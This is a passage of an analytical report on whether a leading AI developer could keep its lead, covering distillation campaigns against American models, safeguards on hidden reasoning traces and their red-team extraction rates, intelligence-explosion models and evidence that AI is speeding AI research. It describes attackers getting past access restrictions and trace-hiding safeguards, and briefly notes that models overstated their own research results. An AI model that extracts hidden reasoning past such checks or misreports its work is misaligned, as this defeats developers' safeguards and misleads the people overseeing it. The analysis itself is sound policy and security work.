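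In the discussion of his 2021 review, Kokotajlo still thought that leaks would probably speed up less than technological progress, and that this made a decisive advantage more likely than in past industrial transitions. He was no longer sure that this effect would outweigh the automatic shrinking of time leads. Secrecy seems least likely to stop the leader's closest American competitors, which can legally hire its staff and study its products with AI nearly as good as its own. It may hold back a weaker company for longer, unless a government steals the model for that company.

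## Copying a model through its own product

A company that sells access to its model also sells examples of how that model solves problems. A rival can save the answers and train its own model on them, without spying or stealing the model's weights. This is called distillation. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese developers of doing it on an industrial scale. Some of those developers make the open-weight models that stay closest to the frontier. A leader that wanted to hold them back would need to know how much of their progress comes from copying, and whether it could stop the copying without closing its own business.

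### What a follower gets from a stronger model

Distillation is an ordinary part of AI development. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes it as an efficient way to pass skills from a large "teacher" model to a smaller "student" with little loss of performance. Developers distil their own large models to make versions that cost less to run, and OpenAI offers tools that let business customers train custom versions of its models. American companies object when a competitor distils their models without permission to build a rival system.

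A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text (pre-training). Developers then train it to solve problems and give useful answers (post-training). *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by CNAS, a Washington think tank that wants the government to act against the practice, explains how a stronger model can help with both stages.

The simplest method is imitation, in which the follower asks the stronger model to solve many problems, then trains its own model to produce the same solutions. The follower can also ask the stronger model to invent new problems or to find errors in the follower's existing data.

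A stronger model can serve as a grader too. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and receives a reward when it succeeds. A short program can check a sum, but it takes a capable model to judge whether a large piece of software has been correctly translated into another programming language. A follower that lacks such a grader can send its model's work to the leader's model. Imitation and reinforcement learning also complement each other, because a model learns little from problems it never solves, and studying good solutions helps it solve more of them.

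The most valuable material is a model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which it writes out before it answers. The student can learn from the approaches the teacher tried and how it detected and responded to mistakes, as well as from its final answer. OpenAI shows its customers only a summary of the trace.

To find out how much the summary protects, OpenAI ran an experiment that it published on 20 November in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) gives the details. A model of the GPT-6 Astra class carried out programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of one weaker model, one on summaries of the teacher's reasoning and the other on the full traces, and gave both a small amount of reinforcement learning. Two cybersecurity tests produced these scores when the students could reason at the greatest length:

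| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The advantage of training on long reasoning traces disappeared when the student models had about 16,000 tokens (word fragments) for reasoning instead of about 520,000. With the smaller limit, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, compared with 13.6% for the student trained on long traces. Long traces may mainly teach a student to make good use of a large number of reasoning tokens.

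Anthropic found a similar gap in programming. 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summarised reasoning scored 71.8%. Both companies' figures compare full traces with summaries, so they do not show how much a student gains from the summaries and answers alone, which any customer can still buy.

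A follower that distills a leader's model still has to pre-train a base model good enough to learn from the traces, decide which skills to ask about, run its own reinforcement learning and find the compute for all of it. Unlike stolen weights, distilled data helps only a company that can already train a good model. The answers also reveal little about the leader's training methods, so the follower may have to collect more data when the leader releases its next model.

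The student may also lack the teacher's safeguards. A model that refuses to help with a biological weapon can still teach general skills in biology, and the follower does not have to train its own model to refuse.

### The campaigns of 2026

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 it told a U.S. House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways to get around OpenAI's access restrictions and harvest its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models. It did not name a culprit, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*.

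*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which Anthropic published on 23 February, gave much more detail. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Claude is not commercially available in China, so the exchanges broke Anthropic's regional restrictions as well as its terms of service.

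Anthropic said it was highly confident about who was responsible. Technical data from the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and in DeepSeek's case the data led to particular researchers. DeepSeek had also used Claude as a grader for reinforcement learning. The MiniMax campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, so a leader should not expect a delay between launching a model and rivals starting to learn from it.

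Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign of 28.8 million exchanges over six weeks through 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop.

Three US security agencies went further in September. In a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. They said, for example, that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

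The dates in this advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several American models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after R1 came out. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, and the agencies may have meant the later versions, but GPT-5 still falls outside the period they give. This inconsistency doesn't refute the accusation, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the advisory for details of how a particular model was trained.

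On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract the reasoning that the company hides from users. Semafor's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported this as an accusation against Moonshot. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) describes a narrower accusation, in which OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot but was unsure whether all of the activity was related. OpenAI published no evidence for the link and told Johnson that it was withholding further information for security reasons.

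OpenAI saw the first signs of the campaign on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it recorded 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. By 28 July, when it said it had fully stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. Many of the 16,000 attempts may have failed. Even if all had worked, they would be far fewer than the 16 million exchanges Anthropic counted, although each hidden trace is probably worth more than an ordinary answer.

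The accused companies have said little in reply. Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment on an earlier accusation about Kimi K3, and Johnson's article on the September accusation includes no response from the company. DeepSeek had denied part of the charge a year earlier, when *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in September 2025. The company told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though the web pages used to train its base model would have contained some AI-generated text.

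Some people in Chinese AI have been more open about the practice. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". It adds that Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer, appeared to confirm in an interview that distillation was widespread.

### Defences and how well they work

OpenAI and Anthropic both focus on protecting reasoning traces. OpenAI trains its models to recognise and refuse attempts to extract their reasoning, and uses separate classifiers (models that sort text into categories) to check requests and responses. It also looks for groups of accounts that behave alike. *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (webindia123, 2026) reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

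OpenAI tested its protections by having six AI models attack them. The models adapted their attacks to the responses they received and had only the information available to an outside user. They extracted the reasoning behind an earlier request in 54.0% of attacks on GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% of attacks on GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November. The success rate for extracting reasoning about the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

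At these rates, an attacker would need about 18,500 attempts to collect 10,000 traces from the old system and 5 million to collect them from the new one. That many attempts would be expensive and hard to hide. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and a company with skilled engineers and months to work on it might find a weakness that the six automated attackers missed. The models also changed between the two measurements, so the improved safeguards may not account for the whole drop in the success rate. OpenAI has begun to apply some of these safeguards to GPT-6 Astra.

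In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence from real traffic, which suggested that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. It also reported that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after their attacks began. The estimate has the advantage of covering real distillers, but it presumably misses any that Anthropic has not recognised.

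Another possible defence is to make a model's answers less useful as training data. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. If the suspicion is wrong, an honest customer gets a worse answer without knowing it. Methods that alter the answers for every user have also had problems. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that the best earlier methods significantly harmed the original model's performance as well as the copy's, which made them impractical for commercial use. Hidden marks in the text might later prove that a rival had copied it, but they tended to produce enough false positives for the rival to plausibly deny copying.

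A single company's defences also cover only its own models. Anthropic warned that attackers could turn to a less protected model, and in autumn 2026 several models had nearly equal ability. CNAS points out that cloud companies that resell a developer's model may see traffic that the developer cannot, but their privacy promises limit what they can do with it. Once a Chinese developer releases an open-weight model with distilled skills, other developers can train on that model without contacting an American company. A leader can therefore best protect the skills that only its newest model has.

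### What customers lose

Hidden reasoning makes it harder for honest customers to check a model's work. O'Shei (2026), a developer, argues in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to follow what an AI agent is doing. O'Shei accepts that the written reasoning is not always reliable, but says it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. A customer who sees only a summary may discover the problem only after the agent has deleted something important.

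*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes a compromise in which a small model rewrites each trace to make it less useful as training data while keeping it easy for people to follow. The small model removes the main model's self-talk and reorders the intermediate conclusions.

The new protections also restrict how developers build software on top of a model. An agent that works for hours accumulates a long conversation, and developers often shorten the earlier parts to save money. With GPT-6.2, changing an earlier part makes OpenAI's system discard the reasoning that came after it. The model must then reason again, which raises costs, causes delays and can make the answer worse, according to 日本時事新聞. Developers can avoid much of this if they rebuild their software around OpenAI's own tool, which shortens conversations without losing the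 reasoning.

Anthropic introduced a similar restriction for new accounts on several models, and then for all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. It acknowledges that customers had legitimate reasons for making such changes. Its classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests. It has charged for blocked requests since 24 September. OpenAI's November report gives no figure for how often its safeguards block honest customers.

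### How much of the followers' progress comes from copying

The strongest claims about how much distillation helps rivals come from companies with an interest in the answer. Anthropic said in February that Chinese laboratories' rapid advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. In the same post it argued for restricting China's access to chips, since both training and large-scale distillation need them. OpenAI also wants tighter chip controls. If distillation explains the Chinese laboratories' success, their success is weaker evidence that chip controls have failed. The companies may still be right, and they can see traffic that nobody else can, but outsiders cannot check most of what they report.

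Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that builds open models, estimated that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens in the supervised part of R1's post-training, where a model learns to imitate good solutions. CNAS, which cites both figures, concludes that even a third of the extracted tokens would exceed R1's dataset "by orders of magnitude".

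A third would actually be between 8 and 21 times as large, and the three companies did not take equal shares. If their exchanges were of similar length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contained between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than R1's dataset, and MiniMax's 13 million contained between 120 and 325 billion. On these numbers, copying from Claude could account for a large part of MiniMax's post-training data but much less of DeepSeek's, although DeepSeek may have taken more from other companies' models.

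The number of tokens is also a poor measure of how much a model improved. Measuring the improvement cleanly would require training the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS says that outside analysts have neither the base models nor the data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI has made limited measurements on publicly available distilled models, which CNAS says improved meaningfully on specific benchmarks. Those results may not apply to a frontier model trained on many kinds of data.

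Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming and science than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could produce that pattern if programming skills are easier to extract, but Chinese developers may also have chosen to spend scarce compute on the skills that customers pay for. CNAS concedes that the available evidence cannot distinguish between these explanations.

CNAS still thinks the effect is large. It argues that for capable companies in a fiercely competitive market, large distillation campaigns would be a "remarkable strategic error" if they weren't worthwhile. This is a good reason to think that distillation is useful, but a campaign that costs little can be worth running even if it saves only a few weeks. CNAS gives better evidence of a large effect when it observes that China's industry for expert-written training data is relatively undeveloped. A Chinese developer without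 good suppliers has more to gain from copying than American developers, who can buy such data from specialised suppliers.

The new defences may provide a rough test of how much the followers depend on distillation. If they depend on it heavily, they should fall further behind as reasoning traces become harder to obtain. This had not happened by early November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out closer to the frontier than Kimi K3 had, by Raschka's measure. But Moonshot could have collected the data for the newer model before the defences tightened, so models released in 2027 will be better evidence.

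It seems likely that distillation shortens the followers' lag, though nobody has measured by how much, and that it helps some companies much more than others. Chinese developers also have their own engineers, base models and published research, so cutting off distillation would probably slow the best of them without stopping them. Copying is more useful for catching up than for overtaking, because a follower can copy only skills that the leader's available models already have.

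### Selling access means selling training data

Toner (2026) told the US Senate in written testimony that AI companies must balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to access. Distillation makes this especially awkward because the distiller is also a paying customer. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up "meaningful revenue" by turning away trillions of tokens of distillers' traffic. Anthropic admitted that the industry's incentives often favour doing nothing, since defences cost money and distillers pay. CNAS disagrees, arguing that helping a competitor loses a developer more than it earns from the sales.

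CNAS is probably right that a leader could easily afford to lose its sales to distillers. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, ten trillion tokens would bring in $100 million, or less than 0.2% of Anthropic's annualised revenue. Doing without its other customers would be much harder, and any of them might save the model's answers and pass them on.

The first company with AGI would face the same choice, but rivals would gain more by copying its model. If it sold access, rivals could train their own systems on its answers in nearly any kind of intellectual work, including AI research. Its defences could reduce this copying but probably not end it. Rivals would have no answers to train on if the company sold nothing, but it would then have to pay for its chips and staff without the income from its best product.

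## Whether automated AI research would make a lead grow

Kokotajlo concluded from his toy model that a leader can keep its time lead while the whole field speeds up only if it causes much of the speed-up itself. AI that does AI research would give a leader a way to do this, because the leader could put a huge number of automated researchers to work on its next model while its rivals still relied mostly on people. Whether the rivals would then keep falling further behind depends largely on how much each improvement helps produce the next and how soon the rivals get automated researchers of their own. In late 2026 AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, but Anthropic had not pulled away from its closest competitor.

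### How an intelligence explosion would work

Suppose a company builds a system that can do all the work of its researchers, from choosing ideas to running experiments. Training such a system takes far more compute than running one copy, so the chips that trained it can then run a great many copies. The research organisation Forethought estimated in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that a frontier model of the time could probably be run as hundreds of thousands of copies, and expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. The copies look for better algorithms, training methods and data. Their discoveries make the next system more capable or mean it needs less compute to run, so the same chips can do more research than before, and the cycle repeats.

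Automating AI research would immediately make progress much faster. Forethought estimated that AI software was becoming twice as efficient about every six months, and guessed that automated research might cut this to a month or two. Later progress would depend on how quickly the good ideas ran out.

Forethought illustrates this with an example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers make AI twice as efficient. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Because each doubling takes longer than the last, progress slows toward a halt.

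Now suppose the difficulty of finding new ideas rises more slowly, so that each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before. The first doubling still takes two months, but the next takes six weeks and the one after that about five. Taken literally, the example reaches infinite efficiency after eight months, though in reality something would stop it first, such as a physical limit.

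The difference depends on a number that Forethought calls r, which is how many times software quality doubles each time total research doubles. If r is 1, progress continues at a steady pace. If r is above 1, each doubling of quality comes sooner than the last. In these examples, r is about 0.6 when progress slows and about 1.7 when it accelerates.

Automated research would still matter if r were below 1. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in just under a year. Forethought compares this very roughly to the recent yearly pace of progress from better software, better chips and higher spending combined.

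Measurements of r are uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. None of these fields is much like building a frontier model, and counting researchers is a crude way to measure research. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an adjusted estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and puts the chance that software progress would accelerate on its own at about 50%.

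Even with r above 1, the cycle cannot run faster than its slowest step. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and training a new frontier model takes about three months. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that if each cycle takes at least some fixed time, progress can still be faster than exponential but cannot become infinite in a finite time. Better software could shorten training runs, but probably not to almost nothing.

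### What an explosion would do to a lead

If the explosive example included a rival that had the same number of chips but automated its research three months after the leader, then seven months after starting, the leader would be ahead by a factor of 32. Its software would have improved 128-fold and the rival's only fourfold. In the fizzling example, the leader would be ahead by a factor of two.

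The time lead is still three months, though, so the leader gets lasting control only if it can use that time to do something its rival cannot undo, such as disabling the rival's data centres or persuading a government to close them.

The capability lead would also shrink again once the leader's progress slowed. Forethought estimates that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude (a trillionfold) before it approached physical limits, but in one scenario it finds fairly plausible, a software explosion slows after a thousandfold gain. A rival three months behind would then draw almost level about three months after the slowdown, so a leader that had used its advantage to sell better products would have gained about one quarter of strong sales.

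The first company with AGI may lose its lead to one that automates its research slightly later but has more chips. If the rival in the example had twice as many chips as the leader, it could run twice as many AI researchers and finish each step in half the time. It would start three months late and overtake the leader about six months after the leader began. The example leaves out the compute that experiments need, and counting it would probably make a large stock of chips even more valuable.

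### Three feedback loops

AI could also speed up its own progress by helping to make better chips and more of them. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops and gives very rough estimates for each.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that progress would accelerate through this loop alone | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | Training new models, which takes months | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
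| Chip technology | Research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Fitting new technology into factories and printing chips, which takes many months | 65% | 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | All the labour of building and running chip factories | Building factories, which takes years | 80% | 5 orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth |

The software loop favours a single company, because one with its own chips and algorithms can run the whole loop in its own data centres. Forethought thinks power could concentrate in one country or even one company if the software explosion were large enough. AI companies will probably automate this loop first, since the work is entirely virtual and they can collect training data from their own staff.

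A company that wanted better chips would need help from chip designers, factory owners and machine makers in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Any of them could also sell to its rivals or bargain for a share of the gains. Chip production involves even more companies, as well as mining, construction and energy. Forethought thinks chip production could favour countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia.

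By these estimates, the loop that most favours one company is the least likely to accelerate on its own. AI progress could therefore become extremely fast without any one developer controlling it. The estimates leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, so the overall chance of acceleration is lower than the odds in the table.

### RAND's model of a growing lead

RAND's 2026 economic model combines self-improving AI with two slower kinds of feedback. It tracks three gaps between a leading bloc and a follower. The technology gap, Δx, is how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, Δz, is how much more work the leader's AI does. The hardware gap, Δh, is how much more capacity the leader has to run AI. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means the blocs are level, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

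Three equations give the change in each gap per year:

change in Δx = φ + λx × Δx + β × min(Δz, Δh)

change in Δz = ξ + ρ × Δx + λz × Δz − τ × max(0, Δz − Δh)

change in Δh = ψ + μ × Δy + λh × Δh

Δy is the gap in income per person, which depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. The "min" means the leader learns only from AI it has the hardware to run, and the "max" means hardware limits deployment only when there is too little of it. The other symbols represent the strength of each effect.

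| Symbol | What it stands for | Range in RAND's simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
| λx | Whether the technology gap feeds its own growth (positive) or shrinks through imitation (negative) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap shrinks | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap shrinks | −0.37 to −0.10 |
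| β | How much the leader's technology improves through wider use | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage slows deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much an income advantage speeds up hardware growth | 0.003 to 0.1 |

A positive λx represents an intelligence explosion in the model. The leader's better AI does better AI research, so the technology gap grows faster as it widens. The lead then keeps growing after the head start ends, whatever happens elsewhere in the model.

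A lead can also grow when λx is negative, through the feedback between use and quality that RAND calls the development flywheel. If hardware is plentiful, the lead grows when

βρ > λxλz

The left side, βρ, is the strength of the flywheel, and the right side, λxλz, is the strength of the forces that close the gaps. λx and λz are both negative here, so their product is positive. If imitation and market saturation close each gap by about 20% a year, λxλz is about 0.04. The lead then shrinks if β and ρ are both 0.1, since their product is 0.01, but grows if both are 0.3, since their product is 0.09.

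When hardware is scarce, the leader can deploy more AI only by buying more hardware out of its extra income, and the condition for the lead to grow becomes βμ > λx(λh + μ). In one of RAND's illustrations, the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware each shrink by about 15% a year, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. The lead would grow with plentiful hardware, since 0.08 is greater than 0.0225, but it shrinks when hardware is scarce, since 0.01 is less than 0.03. A chip shortage can therefore protect a follower, although it protects a rich leader instead if μ is high enough.

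### What the simulations found

RAND ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from these ranges. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded to it either quickly or slowly. Depending on these two settings, the blocs converged in 20% to 24% of runs, while in 39% to 62% the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. In the remaining runs the lead grew, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer than the follower.

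Self-reinforcing research was present in 96% of the runs with a hundredfold gap. Of the other 82 runs that reached this gap, 80 did so through reinvestment in hardware and two through the development flywheel. According to the RAND author's summary, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion, with some runs taking only three, and 14.5 years without one.

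The simulations also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. Strong denial measures, such as tight controls on the leader's access to advanced chips and on its hardware supply chains, prevented a hundredfold gap in 11.5% of cases with an intelligence explosion and 92.8% of cases without one. A milder policy, keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, prevented that gap in at most 0.8% of cases with an intelligence explosion and at most 19.3% of cases without one.

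### How much depends on the assumptions

These percentages depend on the range RAND chose for λx, so they are not probabilities. RAND drew λx evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, which made research self-reinforcing (a positive λx) in about 2,500 runs and not in the other 1,500. A hundredfold gap appeared in roughly 78% of the runs with a positive λx, but in only about 5% of the others. Someone who gave self-reinforcing research a 10% chance would get about a 13% chance of a hundredfold gap from the same simulations.

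The highest value of λx comes from a short calculation. RAND starts from Forethought's estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, which is a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in logarithms. It assumes that automated research makes this four times as fast, so the leader gains three times the normal rate on top. It then assumes that half of software progress matters for the technology gap, and that a quarter of the speed-up survives imitation by the follower:

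0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

The quarter is a guess, and it seems rather high for American companies that hire each other's staff and buy each other's products. λx is proportional to it, so λx would be about 0.2 if a tenth of the speed-up survived and about 0.1 if a twentieth did. The formula leaves out the catching-up that would happen anyway, so it can never give a negative number. If that catching-up continued at RAND's central rate of 15% a year, the technology gap would stop adding to its own growth once less than about 7% of the speed-up survived.

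The calculation also treats a faster pace as self-reinforcing growth. If the leader's technology improves faster than the follower's by a fixed amount, the gap grows by the same 0.5 every year. But the model multiplies λx by the gap, so the gap grows exponentially. A gap of 1 means the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. From there, ten years of fixed additions would bring the gap to 6, while a λx of 0.5 would bring it to about 148. A gap of 6 would still make the leader's technology 400 times as good, so the error does not rule out dominance. But if the follower also closed 15% of the gap each year, the gap would stop growing at about 3.3 with fixed additions, a 28-fold advantage. For the gap to grow exponentially as it does in the model, the leader's speed-up would have to keep increasing as it pulled ahead, which an r above 1 would produce.

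The result for denial measures depends heavily on another assumption, that even the strong version lowers λx by only 0.06. Since the positive values of λx ran up to 0.50, a cut of 0.06 could turn only about 12% of them negative, close to the 11.5% of cases in which denial worked. The simulations therefore show that a small reduction in a strong feedback rarely stops an intelligence explosion, not that an explosion is nearly impossible to stop.

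The blocs in RAND's model are also economies rather than companies. A follower has to pay for hardware out of its own income, so falling behind makes it harder to catch up. A company can raise money from investors who expect it to catch up, rent chips from a cloud provider or merge with another company. The follower in the model also faces one leader and has no allies, while in 2026 the leading developer had several strong competitors that could use each other's models. RAND also notes that catching up does not get easier in the model as the gap widens. If it did, some runaway leads would eventually stop growing, though they would still be very large.

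The model is more useful for showing what a lead depends on than for predicting how large it will get. Unless research reinforces itself, a head start rarely turns into dominance within 20 years. Whether it does so for one company depends on how much of the benefit its rivals can obtain.

### Whether a follower could use the leader's own model

Rivals could get some of the benefit of automated research by buying access to the leader's models. Suppose a leader develops three generations of models, each of which helps to build the next, and then sells access to the third. A follower could use that model to help build a fourth. The follower might then have a better model than the one the leader sells, without paying to develop the earlier generations.

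The leader could forbid customers to use its model for building competing systems, but it would struggle to enforce the rule. A request to speed up a training program looks much the same whether it comes from a rival or a university. Rivals could also conceal their identity by using other customers' accounts, as Chinese developers allegedly did to distil American models.

The usual reply is that the leader would keep its best model for itself and sell a weaker one, or sell only narrow tools and finished products. By the time the follower was using the third-generation model, the leader would already be using the fourth to build the fifth. The leader could also cap each customer's use of the model, which would hinder large-scale research because it would take a lot of compute.

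Holding a model back for a fixed time gives the leading developer little advantage at first, but much more during an intelligence explosion, when research speeds up. Suppose the model it rents to rivals is always three months behind the one it uses internally. If AI's research ability doubles every six months, the internal model is about 1.4 times as good at research as the rented one, so rivals are at only a small disadvantage. If that ability doubles every month, the internal model is eight times as good.

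Holding back the best model works only if nobody else sells an equally good one. A follower that cannot use the leader's best AI can pay for the runner-up's, or run an open-weight model on its own chips, which in December 2026 would have left it about three months behind the best public model. Holding back also costs the leader revenue, and fails if someone steals the weights. The fast-follower objection is therefore strong while several companies are close together, but weak once one company is well ahead of all the others.

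### How much AI has sped up research so far

The full feedback loop needs AI that can invent new methods without human help. Epoch AI tested this directly by asking models to find a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that was new to the models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the human technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but still did not match the human technique, and they had already been exposed to it.

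The test covered only one technique, and stronger models have come out since. AI can also speed up a company's research without inventing anything on its own, because staff can supply the ideas and leave the programming and experiments to AI. Evidence from inside AI companies suggests this is happening.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal test results, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about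 80% of it to help from AI.

The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The tasks mostly had clear answers, which may make progress look faster than it is on messier work. METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that was the reason, a leading company thinks its discoveries about research are worth hiding from rivals.

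If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it has probably sped up the research work itself by much more than a factor of two. Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI assistance does not give a company more chips or data, and that good ideas get harder to find. Researchers who work twice as fast therefore make less than twice as much progress.

These diminishing returns could also weaken the feedback loop, but METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds its own successors) less than a year away. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at twice the fastest pace of progress sustained before AI contributed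 much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold, and Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" it. But the extrapolations assume that the acceleration compounds, and one doubling does not show that another will follow.

In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from a randomly assigned model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If this held across all research, a company with a new model to itself would gain a large advantage over rivals using an older one. But this was a small pilot with a single task, and the task had an easily measured goal, which suits AI unusually well.

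The companies' own figures show a large increase in activity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though progress may not have increased as much. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI had also gained more compute, so AI was not the only cause.

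OpenAI expects that limited compute and hard-to-automate tasks could hold back further gains. Even a few such tasks can greatly limit the speedup. If AI did four-fifths of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only five times as fast.

Some public evidence shows no clear acceleration. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected records for seven problems in which researchers try to make algorithms more efficient, including training a small language model and compressing text. As of August 2026, none showed a clear change of pace like those in mathematics and in the discovery of software flaws. AI contributed to two of the records. Companies may be keeping their best improvements secret, but the lack of a clear change is still surprising because small public problems like these are easy for AI to help with.

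None of these studies compares the speed-up at one company with the speed-up at its rivals, and a lead grows only if the leader speeds up more. If only Anthropic had gone from 14 to 28 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, it would have gained more than a point a month on everyone else. Yet OpenAI's best public model was about level with Anthropic's in November 2026. OpenAI has its own strong AI systems for doing research, and a company without them can rent Claude or GPT-6. So far, AI assistance seems to have sped up the leading companies by similar amounts.

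## Revenue, price competition and new entrants

Automated research requires paying for a lot of chips. In autumn 2026 Anthropic nearly covered its costs from sales, while OpenAI lost more than a dollar for every dollar it took in. Neither company could go without sales for long. A leader with enough money could also try to spend it on keeping rivals out, but economic theory suggests that this works best against a single challenger, and by that autumn there were about a dozen.

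### What a frontier model costs and who pays for it

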